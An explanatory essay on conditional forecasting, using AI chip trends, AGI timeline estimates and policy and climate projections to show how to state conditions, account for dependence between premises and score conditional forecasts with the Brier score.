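A single event can affect several premises. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) describes how a war over Taiwan could stop the factories that make nearly all advanced AI chips, while the threat alone could scare off the investors who pay for them. A severe depression would cut both research and investment.

Suppose such a crisis has a probability of 0.2. If it happens, T has a probability of 0.4 and S has a probability of 0.2. If it doesn't, the probabilities are 0.9 for T and 0.7 for S. Overall, T still has a probability of 0.8 and S of 0.6. Even if T and S are otherwise unrelated, the chance that both hold is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.52. The possibility of such a crisis would therefore account for half the gap between 0.48 and 0.56.

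The outcome can also affect the trend, because AI revenue pays for chips and for research on better ones. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest system for training an AI model cost $4–5 billion in 2024. If costs kept growing at the same pace, such a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the post, the last figure is out of reach unless AI has become much more capable by then. S may therefore depend on early success of the kind Y describes.

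A forecaster can avoid circular reasoning by estimating events in date order. They might first estimate how likely AI is to earn enough by 2029 to justify larger budgets, then estimate S and T for each outcome, and finally Y. Delays in the industry make this easier, because they mean that this year's revenue mostly affects the supply of computing several years from now. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years, and that Meta's Hyperion data centre has a lead time of four to five.

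Finally, a trend's continuation is evidence about other conditions, as in the earlier example about demand for AI. If T holds, demand for AI was probably strong and there was probably no war over Taiwan, and both make S more likely even if T does nothing to cause it. A comment on *Slowdown After 2028* distinguishes the effects of a slowdown from what it would be evidence of. The commenter expects that if computing grows much more slowly by 2029, AI progress will become obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to make full use of the computing they already have. That estimate deliberately leaves out the "evidential update", which is what we would learn about AI from the slowdown itself, for example that if investors have stopped raising their budgets, AI has probably already disappointed them.

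Dependence can also lower the joint probability. If chips improve quickly, some buyers may get all the computing they want from a smaller budget, which would make S less likely given T. With T at 0.8 and S at 0.6, the joint probability could be as low as 0.4.

### A chain of ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used conditional probabilities on a much larger scale in their entry to an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. They took "human cost" to mean $25 an hour, split the arrival of such AI into ten steps, and gave each step a probability assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. They later repeated the exercise for 2100.

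| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Robots become cheap and capable | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
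| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The 46% estimate for chips and power shows how much dependence can matter within a single step. Nobody knew how many chips the AI would need, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated seven levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion, as equally likely. They thought the industry would almost certainly meet the lowest needs and fail to meet the highest. Averaged over the seven levels, the chance of enough wafers was 51%. The same method gave a 57% chance of enough electricity.

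An AI that needs few chips also needs little power, so when one requirement is easy to meet, the other usually is too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore multiplied the chance of having enough wafers by the chance of having enough power at each level of need, then averaged the results. At 10 million wafers, for example, the chance was 50% for wafers and 67% for power, or 34% for both. The average across the levels was 46%, whereas multiplying the two overall averages would have given 29%.

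They also say that their unconditional probability for growth in chip and power production on this scale is "substantially lower" than 46%. The two figures are compatible because the first four steps have only a 2.3% chance of all succeeding. The unconditional figure therefore depends almost entirely on the other 97.7% of futures, where there is much less reason to build so many factories. If production grew enough in 5% of those, the unconditional probability would be about 6%. A forecaster who looked up the industry's current plans and used 6% instead of 46% would cut the final answer from 0.4% to 0.05%.

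For other steps, assuming the earlier ones succeed makes the next one less likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected rival powers to feel threatened by a country close to building such AI, so they put the chance of a severe war at 40%, higher than they would have otherwise. They gave such a war a 75% chance of delaying the AI beyond 2043, which left a 70% chance of avoiding a delay.

The chain also contains an assumption much like T. To work out how many chips the AI would need, they supposed that by 2038 hardware would be 100 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's H100. That requires growth of about 36% a year for 15 years, slightly faster than the long-run trend. They say their unconditional probability for such cheap and efficient chips is substantially lower too. But they don't give a separate figure for it, so a reader whose confidence in the trend differs from theirs can't just replace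 one number in the table.

### Whether long chains push estimates down

Critics said the paper committed the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* defines this as listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. The standard example is from 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall.

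Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. The more likely mistake was to keep the later stages at 50% after supposing that Trump had passed the earlier ones, because a candidate who has passed four stages is probably much stronger than Silver thought. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who makes the same point, saying that a forecaster considering a late stage has to imagine what they would believe if every earlier stage had succeeded.

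A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose an outcome needs five steps, and a forecaster is evenly divided between two views of the subject. Each step has a 0.9 chance of success on the optimistic view and a 0.3 chance on the pessimistic one. Judged separately, each step has a probability of 0.6, and multiplying the five together gives 0.08. But the correct probability is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, which is 0.30. After four successes the optimistic view is almost certainly right, so the fifth step has a probability of 0.89, not 0.6. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the correct answer, but people find it hard to revise their whole view of a subject when they only imagine a success and don't see it happen.

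Critics also objected that progress on one step can make up for a shortfall on another. More efficient algorithms, for example, could produce the same outcome with fewer chips. Requiring every step to reach a fixed standard therefore excludes some cases in which the outcome could still happen.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both complaints. They say that their steps are general enough to cover many routes, that their conditional figures differ from their unconditional ones, and that the 41% for 2100 proves the framework can produce a high number. They also advise readers who think several steps will succeed or fail together to keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%. For T and S, that would give 0.6, the highest possible joint probability.

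Their reply to the complaint about substitution is fairly good, since the step for chips and power already averages over very different needs, and the step for war allows for wars that cause no serious delay. The 41% is a weaker defence. It shows that multiplying nine high probabilities gives a fairly high result, which nobody disputed, but not whether the figures for 2043 are too low.

At least one of these probabilities doesn't seem fully conditional. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a depression within 20 years at 10%, which matches a historical rate of one in 200 years, even though by that point in the chain they have already assumed AI that can do nearly any job for $25 an hour. Correcting this alone would hardly matter, because removing the risk of depression entirely raises the result only from 0.40% to 0.42%.

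A mistake shared by every step would matter far more. Halving the chance of failure at each of the ten steps raises the result from 0.4% to 12%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that getting above 10% takes extreme assumptions, but one error can affect several steps, which would be less surprising than ten unrelated errors in the same direction. For example, they estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least a thousand times Bostrom's higher figure. If that estimate is too high, they have probably underestimated the chances of both low running costs and sufficient chips.

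Someone who sees even a one-in-five chance that failure is half as likely at every step should raise the forecast to 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 2.7%. The paper's "less than 1%" is too confident, even for a reader who mostly agrees with it. But the critics have not shown that long chains usually give forecasts that are too low. They rely on arguments and a few famous cases, and people are more likely to remember a chain that missed a surprising success than one that correctly predicted a failure. A long chain is useful for finding which steps matter, if the forecaster also tries several consistent sets of figures and averages the final results.

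### Chips after spending levels off

A current debate is about whether T can hold without S. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the computing power of the largest training systems has grown about 3.55-fold a year. Improvements in performance per dollar account for about 1.4-fold of that, and bigger budgets account for the rest. At this pace, computing power would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. If budgets then stopped growing, computing power would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

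This projection assumes that S fails and chips keep improving at their old rate. Critics reply that this rate depends on growing research budgets, and they expect AI chip sales to provide most of that money. If those sales level off, research budgets will too, and efficiency gains could fall to almost nothing.

Defenders of the projection use the old rate as a definite starting point that others can adjust, without claiming to be confident that the gains will continue. They add that the trend has continued even though people have always struggled to say what would sustain it next. This is a reasonable basis for an assumption, but the date of 2050 then applies only if spending levels off and chips keep improving. In the table for T and S, the probability that only T holds is 0.24, compared with 0.16 that both fail.

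Taken literally, the critics' claim that chips can't improve tenfold without growing budgets also implies that T can't be more likely than S. A forecaster who accepted it would have to give up either the 0.8 for T or the 0.6 for S.

An equation from Whitfill and colleagues helps to show how far the claim holds. They use it for progress in AI algorithms, but it can describe chips as well:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

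For chips, *A* is performance per dollar and *E* is research effort. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra effort helps, and *β* sets how quickly further gains become harder. In the long run, *A* grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*, so its growth rate falls towards zero once effort stops growing. The critics are right about that. But *A* itself keeps rising for a long time. If it was growing at a rate *g* when effort levelled off, then after *t* more years it has multiplied by:

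(1 + *βgt*)^(1/*β*)

Suppose performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years until the end of 2029, which makes *g* 0.277, and research effort then stays flat. Performance per dollar has tripled by then. If *β* is 1, it rises another 2.7-fold by the end of 2035, so the total is about eightfold and T narrowly fails. If *β* is 0.5, the total is about tenfold, right at the threshold. Without the slowdown, the total would be 16-fold.

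The effect on a forecast for 2050 is far larger. With *β* at 1 and a starting rate of 1.4-fold a year, 22 years of flat research effort would multiply performance per dollar by about eight, far short of the factor of about 2,000 required for the projection. Forecasters can treat the link between spending and chips as a moderate correction for 2035, but it has to be a central part of a forecast for 2050.

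Lower chip prices could counteract a slowdown in investment. Another comment on *Slowdown After 2028* argues that chipmakers' profit margins would collapse if investment slowed. The post's author replies that this could save at most about 2.8 of the 22 years. That would make little difference by 2050, but T requires only a tenfold rise, and a price cut that doubled performance per dollar would raise the eightfold gain to 16-fold. Weak demand would probably also end the memory shortage. Companies that make phones and ordinary computers would still pay for some research.

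For these reasons, flat spending seems likely to lower the probability of T by 2035 without making T improbable. This fits the earlier figures, which imply that T has a probability of 0.93 if S holds and 0.6 if S fails.

### Early AI and spare hardware

The date of an outcome can also be evidence about hardware. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarises an argument he presented with Carl Shulman about AI as capable as a person. If such AI arrives early, its developers will probably need nearly all the computing they can afford just to run it. If it arrives late because nobody could write the software, chips will have kept improving, and the developers could run many copies or much faster ones. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang".

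Suppose a given budget can first buy enough hardware to run one such AI in 2030, and performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. If the software isn't ready until 2050, the same budget will run 256 copies. Sandberg concludes that early AI would improve itself only about as fast as the supply of hardware grew, while late AI could improve very suddenly. He sees no coherent case for AI that arrives late and then improves gradually.

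That last step assumes that chips keep improving while the software is late. If progress slowed to a third of its old pace after 2030, the budget would run only about six copies in 2050. AI might also arrive late *because* chips improved slowly, in which case there might be no surplus.

A late arrival of this kind of AI is evidence that chips improved slowly. Suppose T has a probability of 0.6, and the AI has a 0.3 chance of arriving late if T holds and a 0.7 chance if it fails. The probability that T held is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or 0.39, given a late arrival, and 0.78 given an early one. Someone estimating the surplus in 2050 should therefore give less weight to the 256 copies than their original forecast for chips would suggest.

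## Stating and scoring a conditional forecast

A forecaster has to report these probabilities in a form that other people can use now and check in 2036. A bare "50%" could mean either the chance of Y if chips keep improving or the chance of Y overall.

### What to report

Readers need the condition, with its measure, threshold and date. They also need the probability that it holds, the probability of the outcome with and without it, and the combined figure. The **hedge** is the stated probability that the condition fails. It belongs right beside the conditional forecast, because readers easily forget it. Written out in full, the running example looks like this:

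| Part | Running example, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Condition (T) | Performance per dollar of AI chips rises at least tenfold from the end of 2025 to the end of 2035 |
| Measure | Epoch AI's series of purchased chips, weighted by bits, in constant dollars |
| P(T) | 0.60 (defensible range 0.4 to 0.75) |
| Hedge, P(not T) | 0.40 |
| Outcome (Y) | By the end of 2035 the right software exists and enough customers have bought it |
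| P(Y given T) | 0.50 |
| P(Y given not T) | 0.15 |
| P(Y) | 0.36 |

The row for Y is the weakest because it doesn't name the software or specify how many customers are enough, as a real forecast would have to. The last row can be calculated from the others, but it lets readers check the arithmetic and helps anyone who wants only one number.

Even the row for T could be disputed. Epoch AI could revise its figure for the end of 2025 from 1.4 × 10¹² to 1.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. Reaching 1.4 × 10¹³ would then require a rise of less than ninefold. The forecaster should therefore say that the ratio of the end value to the start value determines whether T came true, with both values taken from what Epoch AI shows in early 2036, and name who will calculate it if Epoch AI stops publishing the series.

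Readers who see only the 0.50 can't tell whether Y is likely enough to prepare for, and those who see only the 0.36 can't update it if chip progress stalls in 2031. With the full table, a reader who lowers P(T) to 0.2 after the stall can calculate that P(Y) is now 0.22, provided that the stall makes Y less likely only by making T less likely.

### Moravec's "if"

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations per second. "If this rate of improvement were to continue into the next century", he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would have that much power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. He gave no probability that the rate would continue.

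*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imagined dialogue with past forecasters, treats 2010 as Moravec's failed estimate for the arrival of human-level AI. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted Moravec and called this uncharitable. He thought Moravec had expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Another commenter, Gwern, argued that Moravec saw cheap hardware only as a prerequisite for research to start in earnest. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have improved a wrong argument between 1988 and 1998, as his earlier prediction came to look less likely.

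Moravec's wording favours Christiano on 2010, because the sentence is conditional and gives dates for hardware, not for intelligent machines. But Moravec also made predictions. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he wrote that he had plotted the falling cost of computing "to predict" when a $10,000 computer would reach 10 trillion operations per second, which he put at about 2020 or 2030. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) says that the 1988 book "rescheduled" humanlike performance for personal computers in forty years, and *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) says that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". Daniel Kokotajlo, who skimmed *Mind Children* during the argument, found a passage suggesting that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years. It is therefore a mistake to say that Moravec only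 described what would follow from a trend. He did predict human-level machines, but for about the 2030s, not 2010.

Moravec's hardware forecast did well. In 2004 he reported that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a machine that ran at over 10 trillion operations per second. It cost less than he had forecast and arrived years before his deadline. By then he had raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain to 100 trillion operations per second. If he had given one probability that the trend would continue and another that humanlike machines would follow once the hardware existed, readers could now judge the two forecasts separately.

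An earlier forecast by Moravec shows what happens when a condition fails. In 1974 he estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble a trillion operations per second in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. He then thought this was roughly what the brain needed. Nobody paid for such a project, so the ten-year forecast was neither right nor wrong. Moravec later conceded that his article calling for an investment of that size had been implausible. If the original had included a hedge about the funding, readers would have known that the forecast would probably never apply.

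### A condition that nobody can check

Some forecasters state a condition too vague to check afterwards. In 2022, one writer on AI timelines made his predictions conditional on the world staying "at least remotely normal" and gave that condition no probability. For example, he put a 70% chance on AI computation becoming at least 100 times as efficient by 2043.

His median date for AGI, which he defined as AI capable enough to threaten humanity's future if it goes wrong, was about 2030. If AGI would end normality, the condition probably fails well before 2043 by his estimate, and the 70% applies to only a minority of futures. If the world could stay "remotely normal" after AGI, the 70% might apply to most of them. A reader can't tell which he meant, although it affects how useful the prediction is.

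### A panel's forecast for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled amateur forecasters, states its conditions more carefully. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to two questions from April and May 2026. One asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The other asked in which year that would happen, if it happens. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

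The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 80% gives overall probabilities of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% around 2057, seven years later than the reported median. The condition is easy to leave out. The institute's own heading for this result gives the 2050 median without it, although the text below explains it.

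The 40% is only approximate, because medians don't multiply. Suppose two panels of three experts give exactly the same set of answers to each question, but different people give them:

| | Before 2100 | By 2050 if before 2100, panel 1 | Product, panel 1 | By 2050 if before 2100, panel 2 | Product, panel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Expert B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
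| Expert C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **Median** | **0.80** | **0.50** | **0.48** | **0.50** | **0.20** |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.40 for both panels, but the median expert's overall probability is 0.48 in one and 0.20 in the other. Multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median solves this, but it requires the individual answers. Publishing the spread also helps, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range that covers the middle half of the individual forecasts.

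*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, used the same two-step format. It asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put this at 62%, and the panel then made further forecasts on the assumption that it happens. Anyone could later check whether the condition was met, though people might dispute whether AI "drove" the event.

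### As fast as technically feasible

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates when AI companies will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, gives this a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These figures are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which means, for example, that no government steps in to slow it. The group doesn't estimate how likely that condition is to hold.

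The three forecasters deliberately gave no probability for their assumption. They think a forecast that relies on it is more informative than an attempt to account for every possible slowdown. They have a point, because their model covers software, computing and research but not politics. They also admit that their earlier forecasts were ambiguous. The supplementary material implied that they had allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but they had hardly thought about these, and some of them had assumed there would be none.

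The ambiguity can make a forecast impossible to score. In April, Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave his median for the Automated Coder as mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. If a government limits AI training in 2027 and the Automated Coder arrives in 2031, nobody will be able to tell whether those medians were wrong. The August wording is clearer but still hard to check, because no one can observe how fast progress could have gone. A narrower condition, such as "no government caps the computing used for training before January 2030", would have a definite answer.

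If slowdowns can only delay the Automated Coder, Halstead's forecast implies an overall probability of at most 60% that it arrives by 2030. A reader who gives the condition a 50% chance of holding, and the Automated Coder a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 if the condition fails, gets 45% overall. The condition might not hold. The AI Futures Project itself published proposals for slowing American AI development eleven days before the update, and if the government adopted them, the condition would probably fail.

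### Forecasts on an assumed policy

Central banks and budget offices have published conditional forecasts for decades. The United States Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects spending, revenue and debt on the assumption that current law mostly stays as it is. In August 2012, current law was soon to end many tax cuts and impose automatic spending cuts, and the CBO projected that federal debt held by the public would fall to 58% of national income by 2022. It also published an alternative projection in which Congress prevented most of these changes and debt rose to 90%. Congress made most of the tax cuts permanent the following January. By 2022 debt was about 97%, though the pandemic accounts for much of that.

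Anyone who read the 58% as a prediction was badly misled. But the CBO had good reasons not to say how likely Congress was to change the law. It works for Congress, and giving a probability would have meant publicly guessing how Congress would vote. Members also need a fixed baseline to measure a bill against. If the baseline already assumed a 70% chance that a tax cut would pass, the cut would appear to cost less than a third of its true cost.

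The Bank of England has long based its main inflation forecast on the path of interest rates that financial markets expect, although its own committee sets the rate. If forecast inflation is below the 2% target two or three years ahead, readers infer that the committee thinks the market's path is too high. The forecast is useful partly because it suggests that rates will not follow the path it assumes. But this signal is indirect, and in a 2024 review Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the bank give the forecast less prominence and publish more alternative scenarios. The central banks of Norway and Sweden went further in the 2000s by publishing forecasts of their own interest rates, so readers no longer have to guess what rates they expect.

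The case for leaving out the probability of the condition is strongest when the reader controls the condition. A legislator deciding whether to change a law wants to know what would follow from each choice and doesn't need a probability for that choice. But almost nobody who reads a forecast about T controls the price of chips. These readers must act without knowing whether T will hold, so they need P(T).

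### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate scientists argued in 2001 about whether emissions scenarios should be given probabilities. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, all assuming no new climate policies. Nebojsa Nakicenovic and his team, who wrote the scenarios, deliberately gave them no probabilities. The IPCC then used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, again without saying which part of the range was more likely.

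The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers can't judge how serious a risk is without some idea of its probability. If the experts refuse to provide one, he argued, people who know less about the subject will make up their own. The range allows very different guesses. Treating every temperature within it as equally likely gives an 18% chance of more than 5°C, while assuming a bell curve with 95% of its area inside the range gives 11%. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a calculation the same year that treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and added the uncertainty about the climate itself. Their 90% range was 1.7 to 4.9°C, which puts the chance of more than 5°C below 5%.

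Arnulf Grübler and Nakicenovic replied that scientists can estimate physical quantities from repeated measurements, but emissions depend on what billions of people will choose over a century that can be observed only once. People also react to forecasts, so a prediction of high emissions might lead to policies that prevent them. In their view, assigning probabilities to the scenarios would present opinions as measurements and hide how little anyone knows. They saw scenarios as a way to explore what would follow from different assumptions.

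They were right that nobody can measure such a probability, but the same is true of P(T) and of nearly every long-range forecast that people act on. Their point about reactions is weaker than it looks, because these scenarios already assumed no new climate policies, and a forecaster could have given probabilities on that assumption without predicting the policy response. Later events mostly support Schneider. A later set of scenarios was also published without probabilities, and many studies treated a very high emissions scenario from that set as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters explained in *Nature* that this scenario had become increasingly implausible.

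The best way to address concerns about false precision is to publish a range and the reasoning behind it. A P(T) of "0.6, defensible from 0.4 to 0.75, mostly because of doubt about the growth rate" is hard to mistake for a measurement.

### Scoring the parts

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a conditional probability through a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails. Someone who gives Y a probability of 0.50 if T holds should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Y happens, as long as they get the 50 cents back if T fails. Scoring works the same way, so if T fails, the forecast P(Y given T) is void and counts as neither right nor wrong.

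The most common score for probabilities comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its simplest form it is:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast that turns out completely wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The running example can turn out in four ways:

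| What happens | P(T) = 0.60 | P(Y given T) = 0.50 | P(Y given not T) = 0.15 | P(Y) = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T holds, Y happens | 0.16 | 0.25 | void | 0.41 |
| T holds, Y doesn't | 0.16 | 0.25 | void | 0.13 |
| T fails, Y happens | 0.36 | void | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| T fails, Y doesn't | 0.36 | void | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Suppose a rival gives the same two conditional forecasts but puts P(T) at 0.95. If T fails, the conditional forecasts can't distinguish the two forecasters, but their scores for T differ, at 0.36 for the first and 0.90 for the rival. If neither had published a P(T), the rival's overconfidence would have gone unpenalized. A forecaster could even routinely make bold claims with unlikely conditions, since most of them would never be scored.

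Forecasters also expect their best Brier score when they report the probability they believe. If someone believes that T has a probability of 0.6 and reports 0.6, their expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If they report 0.9 to sound decisive, they expect a worse score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33.

These incentives disappear if the condition is vague. Suppose a forecaster makes ten claims of the form "if the trend roughly continues, this will happen", each with a probability of 0.9. The trend clearly continues in four cases, and three of those outcomes happen. The other six cases are debatable, and three of those outcomes happen too. The forecaster can say that the trend "roughly continued" in the three debatable cases that worked out and broke in the three that didn't. Only seven claims then count, and six of them succeeded, or 86%, with an average Brier score of 0.12.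 Counting all ten gives six successes and an average score of 0.33, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. The forecaster may do this in good faith, because it is easy to take a failed outcome as a sign that the trend broke. To prevent this, somebody else who doesn't yet know what happened to Y should decide whether the condition held.

A single score shows very little about a forecaster's skill. Even if 0.6 is the right probability for T, a forecaster who gives it has a 40% chance of scoring 0.36, which is worse than the score for a forecast of 0.5. It takes dozens of forecasts to tell skill from luck, and more if they are conditional, because a conditional forecast counts only if its condition is met. Out of 50 forecasts whose conditions each have a probability of 0.6, only about 30 will count.

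A forecaster would get the first score for T in 2036, but could get feedback sooner by adding an earlier milestone. A tenfold rise in ten years is the same pace as a 3.2-fold rise in five, so the forecaster could also state the chance of at least a 3.2-fold rise by the end of 2030. At the long-run doubling time of 2.5 years, the random-walk formula without autocorrelation or a break gives a probability of about 0.66. That forecast would score 0.12 if performance per dollar reaches the milestone and 0.44 if it doesn't, and the forecaster would still have five years to revise P(T).
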